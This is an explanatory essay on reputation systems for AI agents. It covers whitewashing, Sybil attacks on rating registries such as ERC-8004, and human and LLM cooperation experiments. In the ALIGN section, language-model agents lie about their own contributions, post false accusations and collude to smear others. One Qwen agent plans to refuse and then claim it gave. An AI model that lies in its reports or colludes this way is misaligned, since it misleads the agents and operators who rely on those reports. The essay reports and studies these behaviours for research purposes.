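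Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem for people on the internet. They called the unrewarded period "paying dues". They showed that a convention of treating newcomers badly can sustain a lot of cooperation, and proved that no equilibrium can do much better. They assumed a large population of players who meet at random, live for a limited time, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes matter because a group that never made any could deter refusals by threatening to end all cooperation after the first one, but a group that sometimes made them would soon have to carry out the threat.

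Honest newcomers owe dues as well as cheats. In the directory, agents last five rounds on average when *d* is 0.8, so if new agents replace those that leave, about a fifth of the members owe dues at any time. If agents last only two rounds, half do. The favours they would have received are lost, and this loss is large in a deployment with many short-lived agents.

Treating newcomers somewhat better weakens the deterrent. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* found that players who help only those with good records must seldom help strangers if they are to defeat whitewashers, which makes the population worse off. In the directory, if newcomers received the usual benefits half the time, a returning agent would lose only half of *s*. The threshold would double from 8.75 to 17.5, even if the others noticed every missed test.

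The group could also charge for names. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's paper, covers this option too. The group could then trust newcomers at once. If the others notice half of all missed tests, a fee of 17.5 credits per name would be enough to deter skipping. An honest agent would recover the fee over five rounds if *s* were 10.5, so the fee brings the threshold back to where it was without whitewashing. But an agent that expected to leave early would have no reason to join.

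The directory is also a fairly easy case, because skipping a test always saves 7 credits. When a better reputation leads others to entrust an agent with more money, the agent can also gain more by stealing. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that earns a fee on the money it handles, but can steal part of that money and start again under a new identity. Suppose the fee is 5%, the agent could steal 60%, and a new identity costs 20 credits. An agent that handles 100 credits a round can earn 5 honestly, or 40 by stealing and paying for a new identity. With a better reputation it might handle 1,000, and could then earn 50 honestly or 580 by stealing. The better reputation is also worth more in future fees, so whether the agent steals depends on how long it would take to rebuild that reputation. The model therefore tracks both an agent's average rating and how much evidence supports it, since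 a new account can match an old one's average long before it has a comparable history.

Some agents may be able to escape a bad reputation without taking a new name, because old ratings fade. In Cairn, ten ratings of 0 give a new agent a score of 0.18. If nobody rates it again, its score recovers to 0.48 after 12 days, close to the 0.5 of an unrated agent. Fading keeps old ratings from misleading people about an agent that has changed, but it also limits how long the group can punish an agent that still behaves the same way.

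### One operator with many names

In a *Sybil attack*, one party runs many seemingly independent identities at once and uses them to produce good ratings. This differs from whitewashing, in which a party takes new names one after another to escape bad ratings. An agent with ten honest ratings of 0 in Cairn could raise its score from 0.18 to 0.72 by giving itself 30 perfect ratings from other accounts it controls. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, but Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

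In the tool directory, an operator could use extra accounts to confirm tests that never took place, slander competitors, or create the dishonest majority that defeated Cairn in the simulations.

One party often runs many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Running many agents isn't an attack in itself, but it makes the number of agents a poor measure of independent opinion.

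Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can discount praise from agents with the same owner. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed reputation system with adequate protection against Sybil attacks.

Some researchers have tried to limit the damage one owner can do with many accounts, without identifying anyone. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. If honest agents extend 20 credits of trust in total to a cluster of accounts, its owner can add thousands more accounts and the cluster will still have only 20 credits. *Anduin* (2026) instead bases ratings on payments that agents have already made for services. An attacker could inflate a simple count of payments by sending the same money in a circle among several wallets, so *Anduin* aims to make faking a good rating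 provably expensive. The expense makes fraud less profitable, although it reveals nothing about motives.

### ERC-8004 in theory and in use

The largest public experiment with agent identities so far is ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and related blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents could find and assess unfamiliar agents from other organisations. It includes separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work.

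The identity registry in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it. The token's owner owns the agent and can transfer it to someone else. The number stays the same after a transfer, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without earning it. A related Ethereum standard for trust between named accounts explicitly passes the trust placed in a name to its new owner, and uses short expiry dates to limit the risk. A developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* also worried that the token doesn't identify the agent's language model, so the agent's behaviour could change completely while its identity stayed the same.

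The reputation registry stores feedback about agents. In one revision of the standard, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it from 0 to 100. Ethereum conceded in that revision that Sybil attacks would still be possible, and expected others to build systems for judging the reviewers. The version now in use requires no authorisation, so any account can rate any agent except one it owns or operates. The rating can be almost any number, and the reviewer can add labels to show what it measures. Reviewers can withdraw feedback but not erase it.

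In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all activity in both registries on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They flagged reviewers as coordinated when the same source first funded their accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
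| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the identities are placeholders, and those in use don't all represent the same kind of thing. One project registered 605 identities for separate services, another 1,243 for assets, and a third 470 for cloud instances. Comparing their scores would mean little even if all the reviews were honest.

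The scores are also easy to manipulate. The registry can report a simple average, and it accepts numbers far outside any sensible scale. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to 0, despite its 1,552 existing reviews. Restricting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would help only a little. A single rating of 100 would still lift the typical agent's average above 90, and would cost about 5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

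Reviewers who share a source of funds may still have different owners, because an exchange or platform may fund many customers' accounts. But the flagged groups did behave suspiciously, and some moved through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with identical labels. Their purpose isn't always clear. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the typical affected score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether the manipulation affected anyone's choice of agent or caused financial losses.

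There is little sign yet that agents use the registry to judge one another. OB-David examined Ethereum's records up to June 2026 in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that 95% of registered agents had no clients. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts, and feedback between registered agents was rare. Agents may be dealing with one another elsewhere without recording it, and Ethereum's relatively high fees may discourage them from leaving reviews.

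The registry's labels could in principle record contributions to a collective good. The ten agents could agree on a label for tool tests and count only reviews that cite a directory entry. Other agents could then check the entry, which they can't do for most of the feedback in the registry today. But the group would still have to decide how to treat new or recently transferred tokens, and the safest choice would be to require dues from their holders.

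## Who grants the reward, and what it costs them

An agent gains nothing from a good record until someone acts on it. In the tool directory, another agent has to read the log and do the tester a favour, and each agent would rather leave that to the others. This is second-order free riding, and Willer thinks status largely avoids this problem.

### Why an opinion is free

In Willer's example, Ann's opinion of Bob rises when she hears that he has been generous. This happens without her deciding on it, whereas she would have to decide to pay him. Experiments support this, since group members readily revise their ranking of one another when they learn something relevant. Bob contributes in order to be well thought of, so Ann rewards him as soon as she hears the news. The group doesn't need a leader or a treasurer, because the reward exists only in its members' minds.

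This works for Ann's opinion, but Bob won't know she respects him unless she says so or treats him better. If he wants respect mainly for the cooperation, influence and gifts that come with it, somebody has to provide those too.

Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, argue that granting prestige requires sacrifice. They imagine a war leader whose victories benefit everyone in the group. One follower does him favours, gives him tribute and looks out for his children. Another does none of this and ends up better off, because he shares in the same victories. Price and Van Vugt therefore expect followers to punish or exclude those who show the leader no respect. Their theory concerns leaders, and they admit that many evolutionary researchers doubt that direct reciprocity can explain cooperation in groups. But they identify a real gap in the argument about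 Ann and Bob, which covers what Ann thinks of Bob but not what she does for him.

*The Enforcement of Moral Boundaries Promotes Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior in Groups* (Simpson, Willer and Harrell, 2017) compared free and costly ways for group members to respond to one another. In the study, 54 groups of four students played nine rounds of a public goods game. In 15 groups, members could rate one another for free after each round, from "very immoral" to "very moral". In 26 groups, they could pay up to 3 units to raise or lower another member's earnings by three times as much. The remaining 13 groups could do neither.

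Students gave a rating at 74% of their opportunities but paid for a reward or punishment at only 36%, so people evidently express more approval and disapproval when it is free. The free ratings worked at least as well as the paid responses. By the last round, students in both kinds of group were contributing more than twice as much as students who could not respond at all. The groups with ratings also earned 28% more than the groups that could not respond, while the groups with paid responses did not earn significantly more.

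The students were anonymous strangers, so a good rating could not help them later. This strongly supports the idea that a free reward can motivate people. It gives weaker support to Willer's virtuous cycle, in which respect leads to more giving, because students tended to contribute more after bad feedback and less after good. They may have cared more about avoiding shame than about earning respect. Even so, when Simpson and colleagues added a final round without ratings, students from the rating groups contributed 83% more than those who had never had any way to respond.

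The kind of approval seems to matter. In a pilot study, ratings of morality raised contributions, but ratings of competence did not. The scores that AI agents give one another in Cairn, the public rating service, measure how well a resource works, so they are closer to ratings of competence.

### Giving credit to a rival

If status is relative, Ann loses rank when Bob gains it, so she has a reason to deny him credit even if her private opinion of him improves automatically.

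Willer argues that people who deny a contributor credit can lower their own status, because others will see them as envious, and obvious selfishness earns little respect. He cites research among the Shuar of South America, in which people who showed more respect for altruists had higher status themselves. The causation might run the other way, since a person whose position is secure risks less by praising others. He also cites evidence that groups think less of members who overrate their own standing, but he leaves the reasons open.

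An AI agent would face a similar penalty only if others could tell that it had withheld credit. They could see in the directory's log that it used an entry and never rated it. But its job may have ended before it could report back, so they would have to look for a pattern over many entries. Rewarding good standing instead of rank would avoid most of this problem.

### Sharing what you know

Information about who is generous is most valuable to someone who has it alone. If Ann is the only person who knows that Bob is a reliable partner, she doesn't have to compete for his time. But if everyone keeps what they know about him to themselves, Bob's generosity earns him hardly any reputation.

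In practice people gossip freely, and Willer suggests several reasons. They may expect information in return, or want to show how well connected they are. He finds deterrence the most convincing reason. Cheating someone who is known to gossip is risky, because many others will hear about it.

Deterrence could work for AI agents too. An operator could have its agent publish a report on every deal that goes wrong, and announce this policy in the agent's public profile. Agents could also trade reports with one another. Most agents would have no reason to show off their connections unless it attracted customers.

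People will also pay to gossip. In an earlier experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, participants who had watched someone play selfishly could pay to send the next player a warning note. According to Quartz's *The scientific case for office gossip*, 76% were willing to, and they paid an average of $1.19 of the $5 they had received for taking part. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that paying for the note did not lower the selfish player's score, and that more altruistic people were more likely to gossip. Concern for the next player seems to explain this better than any of the strategic motives, and an agent without that concern would have kept the money.

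### An experiment on gossip and exclusion

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested how gossip affects a collective good. They recruited 216 people, who played in groups of four across nine sessions of 24 people each. In each round, participants received 10 points, worth 25 cents in total, and chose how many to put into a fund that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. They then moved to a new group, on a schedule meant to prevent any two people from meeting twice in the same game.

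Everyone played three games of six rounds:

1. In the basic game, they only contributed.
2. In the gossip game, they could also send a note about one of their current partners to the people that partner would play with next.
3. In the game with exclusion, they could send the same notes, and those who received them could vote to shut one person out of the coming round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded person earned nothing in that round.

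| Game | Average total contribution (out of 60) | Contribution in round 1 (out of 10) | Trend over six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | 4.9 | Falling |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 6.0 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 6.8 | Rising |

The last total is especially impressive because Feinberg and colleagues counted excluded players' contributions as zero, and players were excluded in 15% of rounds.

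Participants sent a note 85% of the times they could in the gossip game and 82% in the game with exclusion. They wrote mostly about people who had given less than the rest of their group, and the worse the notes about someone, the more likely the next group was to exclude them. People who returned after being excluded gave about 2.9 points more than before, while people who had not been excluded gave 0.3 points more. Groups never excluded their highest contributor, so this experiment did not show the antisocial punishment seen in some others.

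Gossip alone raised contributions but could not sustain them. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning about a new partner also makes people afraid of being exploited, and that without a vote to exclude someone, they can protect themselves only by giving less. Exclusion reduced earnings at first because it left fewer people to contribute. But by round 5, the remaining players were earning more in the game with exclusion than in the other two, and by round 6 the groups were too.

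It is less obvious why anyone voted. When three people played instead of four, the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2, so each player still got back half a point for every point in it. The others therefore lost 2 points each if they shut out someone who would have given 4. They lost nothing by shutting out a complete free rider, but they gained nothing directly either. The voters might benefit if their remaining partners felt safer and gave more. Otherwise the benefit went to strangers who met the excluded person later.

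Voting and gossiping were thus small contributions to a collective good, and people made them willingly. In five of the six rounds, more generous players were also more likely to gossip. An agent that maximised its own points would have had no reason to write a note, and it would have voted against a partner only if it expected the vote to make the others give more. The experimenters' software also delivered every note to the right people and carried out every vote. Agents in a shared deployment would have to arrange this themselves.

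### What each step costs an AI agent

Ann keeps her opinion of Bob for years without effort. An AI agent may have to look him up again in each session, so even this part of the reward takes the agent a little work.

The table gives invented but plausible costs for the directory, where a test costs 10 credits. In the last row, a free rider charges 5 credits for a service that costs 8 elsewhere.

| Step | Cost to the agent that takes it | Would an agent that maximises its own score take it? |
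|---|---|---|
| Read another agent's record | 0.01 credits | Yes, when choosing a partner |
| Write an honest report | 0.2 credits | No, unless reporting brings a return |
| Do a contributor a favour | 2 credits | Only if refusing would hurt its own standing |
| Refuse a free rider a favour | Saves 2 credits | Yes, if the refusal does not count against it |
| Refuse to buy from a free rider | 3 credits | Only if buying would hurt its own standing |

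**Reading** records is designed to be cheap, and it benefits the reader. If one partner in ten would waste a 2-credit favour, checking a partner's record saves 0.2 credits on average and costs 0.01. The directory could lower the cost further by showing each agent's record beside its name.

**Writing a report** is the weak point. Suppose a report costs its writer 0.2 credits and saves each of the nine other agents 0.1. The group gains 0.9 credits but the writer gains nothing, so it faces the same dilemma as a tester, on a much smaller scale. An honest report may also hurt its writer, because recommending a reliable agent that has time for only one job a day means waiting longer for its help.

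Software can take this decision away from the individual agent. In Cairn, a small model can rate tools as an agent uses them, so the operator decides once, at installation, and then pays a little for each rating. A bare vote, like those agents cast on Moltbook, takes even fewer tokens but conveys less information. The directory could require a report before each new search, but an agent that reports only because it must has no reason to be accurate.

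**Favours** depend on a rule under which agents lose standing for turning away contributors but not for turning away free riders. Even then, an agent that refuses a profitable trade with a free rider loses the profit. A free rider that offers something rare or cheap may therefore keep all its customers, whatever its record.

### Deference between language models

Groups also reward contributors by deferring to them. In Barkett's experiment with film reviews, the copy of GPT-4.1-nano in the junior role deferred 35 percentage points more often than the copy in the senior role.

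Much of that gap arose because the senior deferred less. Compared with copies in equal roles, the senior deferred 18 points less often and the junior 15 points more often. The pattern was clearer when Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Making the stronger model the senior cut its deference from 76% to 37%, while the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials either way. In this pairing, the title changed only its holder's behavior, whereas a status reward has to come from others.

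Barkett's conclusion that capability outweighs titles also rests on a comparison between pairs with equal roles. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to its stronger partner 34 points more often than GPT-4.1-nano deferred to a copy of itself, while a junior title added 15 points. However, the comparison changes both the model that defers and the model it defers to, so GPT-3.5-turbo might revise its ratings more readily with any partner.

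Each pair had only one exchange, and the instructions encouraged both models to consider their partner's judgment. Neither model had earned its role, so we can't tell from the results whether an agent would defer to another that had made sacrifices for the group.

Deference also does harm when the contributor is wrong. Suppose an agent answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a diligent tester answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the agent is right 63% of the time, but if it defers to the tester out of respect, it is right only 37% of the time. An agent that wants correct answers should defer to members with better judgment, who may not be those who contributed most.

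### When agents can keep the points

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed language-model agents in small societies, usually of eight, and split each society into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made a series of one-off decisions. In one version it had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked, so giving more meant keeping fewer.

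Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus the points it gave to the other candidate. The results for GPT-4.1-mini show how much the option to keep points mattered:

| Version | Favouritism due to the group label alone | Further favouritism after ten rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives everything away | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| The agent may keep points | 1.8 | 3.8 |

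Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models strongly favoured their own group when giving was free. When those twelve could keep points for themselves, the typical effect of the group label fell from about 6 points to about 2. An agent that loses nothing by giving praise may likewise base it on an irrelevant label, so a free rating may be a poor guide to whom the agent would help at a loss to itself.

Agents that could keep points also became more generous with experience. Without history, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. After ten rounds, all but two models kept no more than 2.8.

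Chen then replaced the real history with invented logs. Agents favoured whichever group their own members favoured in the logs, even when it was the other group. GPT-6 Astra had split its points evenly in nearly every live round, yet it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a log in which each group favoured its own members. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had observed. If they also conform when deciding whether to reward contributors, they will probably reward testers when they see others doing so and become indifferent when they join an indifferent group.

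A candidate's own record could outweigh the group's. In one invented log, the candidate from the agent's own group had given the agent at most 2 of 10 points each time, while the candidate from the other group had given at least 8. When Chen hid the group labels, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, by margins from 1.3 points for GPT-4o to 8.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest models favoured the stingy insider. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also favoured the outsider, by 4 to 5 points. But when Chen displayed the labels, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 again slightly favoured the insider.

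The generous outsider had given points to the agent that was now choosing, so this is evidence of direct reciprocity. A tester in the directory needs rewards even from agents that have never used its entries. Another of Chen's tests comes closer to a collective good. An agent learned that a member of its group had cheated to win a tournament. When run on GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave the cheat nothing if the cheat had kept the prize, but 5.6 points if the cheat had shared it with the group. As a member of that group, the agent may again have been repaying its own benefactor. Several models also gave less to honest winners, on the grounds that the winners needed it less. Agents that reason this way could give the least to contributors who have already earned the most.

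The agents were more willing to spend points on disapproval. They could spend 1 of their 10 points to publicly disavow a cheat from their own group, and at least 96% did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. If the rest of the group had already condemned the cheat, the stronger models spent the point in 67% of cases instead of 100%. Chen attributes this drop to the group having spoken for them, but second-order free riding would look the same. If the group excused the cheat, only 8% of o3 agents still spent the point. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always spent it, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time and Opus 5.5 never did.

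Chen did not compare these agents with others told to maximise their own points, so their spending may be weak evidence of how an agent that has to protect its operator's budget would behave. Prompt wording also strongly affected the smaller models. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero.

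## Experiments with reputation among language-model agents

Several research teams have shown language-model agents how other agents behaved in the past, then measured whether this increased cooperation. Cooperation ranged from very low to almost complete, depending heavily on how much agents gained from a good reputation and on whether they were helping a single partner or contributing to something a whole group would share.

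### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1 so that a model could not simply choose the one called "cooperate".

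The agents played four games:

1. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2.
2. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 points more and the other 2 points less. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly.
3. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
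4. In the public goods game, each of three players can put 1 point into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. A contributor gets back half a point.

In the reputation tests, agents met new partners every round, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Agents saw what their partners had done in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.

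The other arrangements were repetition, mediators and contracts. In repetition, the same players stay together. A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that hands over its decision, and a contract makes players pay one another according to what they do. Mediators and contracts both need something outside the group of players to carry them out.

The table gives the results on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

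| Arrangement | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Reputation, partners' own acts | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
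| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Reputation did worst of the four, with an average of 0.32, and the trust game inflates that figure. The score in that game depends only on whether the first player invests, because sharing the returns moves points between players without creating any. Without the trust game, the better version of reputation averages 0.21.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these arrangements, provided that games with several rounds are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents still have to reach the cooperative one.

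A contract makes this easy because it can change which action earns a player the most points. Suppose a contract requires the other two players in the public goods game to give each contributor a total of 1 point. Contributing then leaves a player half a point better off, whatever the others do. Under reputation, an agent gains from contributing only if later partners respond to its record, and it has to guess whether they will. Agents mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their explanations in the reputation tests, more than under any other arrangement.

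Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if operators kept switching to the models that earned the most. Scores rose to 0.99 or higher under repetition, mediators and contracts. They could not sensibly run this simulation for reputation, so we don't know whether switching would raise scores under reputation too.

### Reputation and a collective good

Of the four games, only the public goods game has a collective good. Its score is the share of possible contributions that players made, which rose from 3% to at most 17% when agents could see one another's records.

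The agents had a selfish reason to contribute. Free-riding once saves an agent half a point. If everyone who sees the record then refuses to contribute for three rounds, the free rider loses half a point per round compared with full cooperation. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is 0.98 points, nearly twice the saving.

But cooperation barely got started. In the first round, when no agent had a record yet, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode between 50% and 100% of the time. Across the reputation tests, agents also defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so free-riding in the first round could lead to more in later rounds. An agent that stopped contributing because its partners were free riders also damaged its own record, and the simpler version of the record did not show that its partners had free-ridden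 first.

Earnings in this game suggest that contributors got little in return. With the fuller record, the reasoning version of Gemini earned 0.95 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had ever contributed. A player that never contributes can't earn less than 1, so Gemini must have contributed and lost points by doing so. Qwen3-30B, which often free-rode in first rounds, earned 1.15, the most of any model.

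Punishment is also harder to target in groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate hurts only the partner, but in a group of three, an agent that withholds its contribution to punish a free rider also hurts the third member, who may have done nothing wrong.

Free riders also affect more encounters when groups are larger. Suppose two of six agents always free-ride. A contributor then has a 40% chance of meeting a free rider in a random pair and a 70% chance of meeting at least one in a random group of three.

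### When more information did not help

The models cooperated less in all four games when given a fuller record, although it ought to make reputation work better by showing whether an agent refused someone who deserved it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good. Each past match appeared with the players' histories nested underneath, so even a short record could become long and hard to follow.

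They also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round, though only in the prisoner's dilemma. The table uses the same scale as before.

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Partners' own acts | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Cooperation was highest with the shortest record, but it was no lower with four rounds than with three. With only three runs per combination, this is modest evidence that longer records reduce cooperation. If they do, it is most likely because these models handled long histories badly.

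When agents saw only their partners' own acts, cooperation fell steadily as the chance of another round increased, though it should have risen.

Part of this result may come from how the score was calculated. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later ones less weight, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score when the chance of another round is 70%, but only about a third when it is 90%. If cooperation faded as bad records built up, the score would be lower at 90% even with agents behaving identically in both cases.

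Another result suggests that cooperation did fade. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Partners without a history appear only in the first round, before any agent has been let down, so this result doesn't establish that agents were punishing good behaviour. They may have been responding to the partner's record or to other agents' failures to cooperate in earlier rounds. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a newcomer in round 8 and comparing how agents treat it with how they treat a reliable partner in the same round.

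Even so, these agents were much better at punishing than at rewarding. They sometimes mentioned reciprocity when they played the same partner repeatedly, but not in the reputation tests. A contributor needs others to treat it well because it helped someone else, and few of these agents seem to have reasoned that way.

### Agents that judge one another in words

Zhu and colleagues got far more cooperation from a system called ALIGN, in which agents tell the whole group what they think of one another. Their main test is the donation game, where giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 5. After each decision, the receiver posts a public message in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Everyone can read all earlier messages before deciding whether to give.

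Nine agents played for 36 rounds, with one pair in each round and no pair meeting twice, so each agent decided only four times whether to give. The researchers told the agents to care only about their own long-run earnings and to value each round at 99% of the one before. In most tests, they also said the game would never end.

The table shows how often agents gave. In the last column, agents valued each round at a tenth of the one before. A benefit of 5 in the next round is worth 0.5 in the current one, so giving is no longer worthwhile.

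| Model | No messages | Messages | Messages, known last round | Messages, future worth little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
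| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini followed the game-theoretic strategy for a selfish player almost exactly, giving when reputation made it worthwhile and refusing otherwise. GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time there were messages, even when giving was a mistake, so its generosity can't have depended on correctly calculating the benefits of reputation.

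Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, while chat models often cooperate too much. The models at the two extremes fit this conclusion well, but those in the middle fit it less well. DeepSeek's chat mode also gave nothing when there were no messages or when the last round was known. With messages, it gave more often than Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which the researchers class as reasoning models.

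Qwen's 69% average is also misleading, because its results varied so much that some runs must have ended near full cooperation and others near none. We would expect this split in a game with two equilibria, one in which everyone helps and one in which nobody does.

When a giver refused, reasoning models criticised it in their messages about 75% of the time, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. The researchers then replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when they did not tell agents what the numbers meant. Even when agents knew that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models still cooperated less than with written messages. A written message such as "others should be wary of this agent" contains both a judgment and advice on how to act on it.

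Some models' cooperation depended heavily on the prompt. In the main tests, the researchers explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without the explanation, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 58% and Kimi-K2's from 73% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose from 60% to 91%, so the explanation seems to have confused it. When the researchers kept the explanation but stopped agents from storing their reflections on earlier rounds, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped giving altogether.

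ALIGN also worked in a simulated market, which is closer to how companies might use agents. Six sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality products, and six buyers chose a seller and what to buy. A customised product sold for 3 whatever its quality, but cost the seller 1 to make if it was high-quality and nothing if it was low-quality. Buyers could warn others in public reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o mini gained nothing overall from reviews. The models that responded best to incentives in the donation game were also among the best performers in the market.

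### Lies and hostile agents

ALIGN does not force agents to tell the truth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once congratulated an agent for cooperating when that agent had refused, and a Qwen agent publicly condemned a giver for a refusal that never happened. Cooperation rates in the main tests were high despite such messages.

Agents had more trouble when givers could also post reports about themselves. Receivers still posted their own accounts, which would usually contradict a giver's lie.

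| Model | Gave, without self-reports | Gave, with self-reports | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

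Zhu and colleagues say ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models when agents can lie. This is true of five of the eight models, but for the other three, the chance to lie nearly destroyed cooperation. In one example, a Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so it could refuse to give, claim that it had given and leave others unsure whom to believe. The whole group ended up earning nothing. Operators of a shared deployment that lets agents describe their own contributions should therefore test the particular models involved, or rely on logs that agents can't write themselves.

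The researchers also added an agent that always refused to give and never posted. Reasoning models criticised it in 92% of encounters, and agents gave to it less often after 30 encounters than after 8, which suggests that its bad reputation spread. But if the group again had nine members, some must have met this agent several times by then, so they may have relied partly on their own memories.

A harder test involved two agents that always refused, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents compared public accusations with their own experience and so still earned more than the two attackers. However, there were only two attackers, and Cairn also coped with liars while they were a minority. The attackers in ALIGN were also unable to create extra accounts or return under new names.

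### Earlier experiments

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepuNet, a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs). Agents form opinions of themselves and others from direct dealings and gossip, then decide whom to stay connected to. RepuNet sustained cooperation, and cooperative agents formed clusters while exploitative ones became isolated.

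According to Zhu and colleagues, however, RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents in the population. This avoids the problem of who helps first. Suppose that in ALIGN's donation game, some agents help only those who have never refused to help, and the rest help nobody. A selfish agent then benefits from always giving if at least about a fifth of the others are conditional helpers (0.99 × 5 × 0.2 is almost exactly the 1 unit that a donor gives up).

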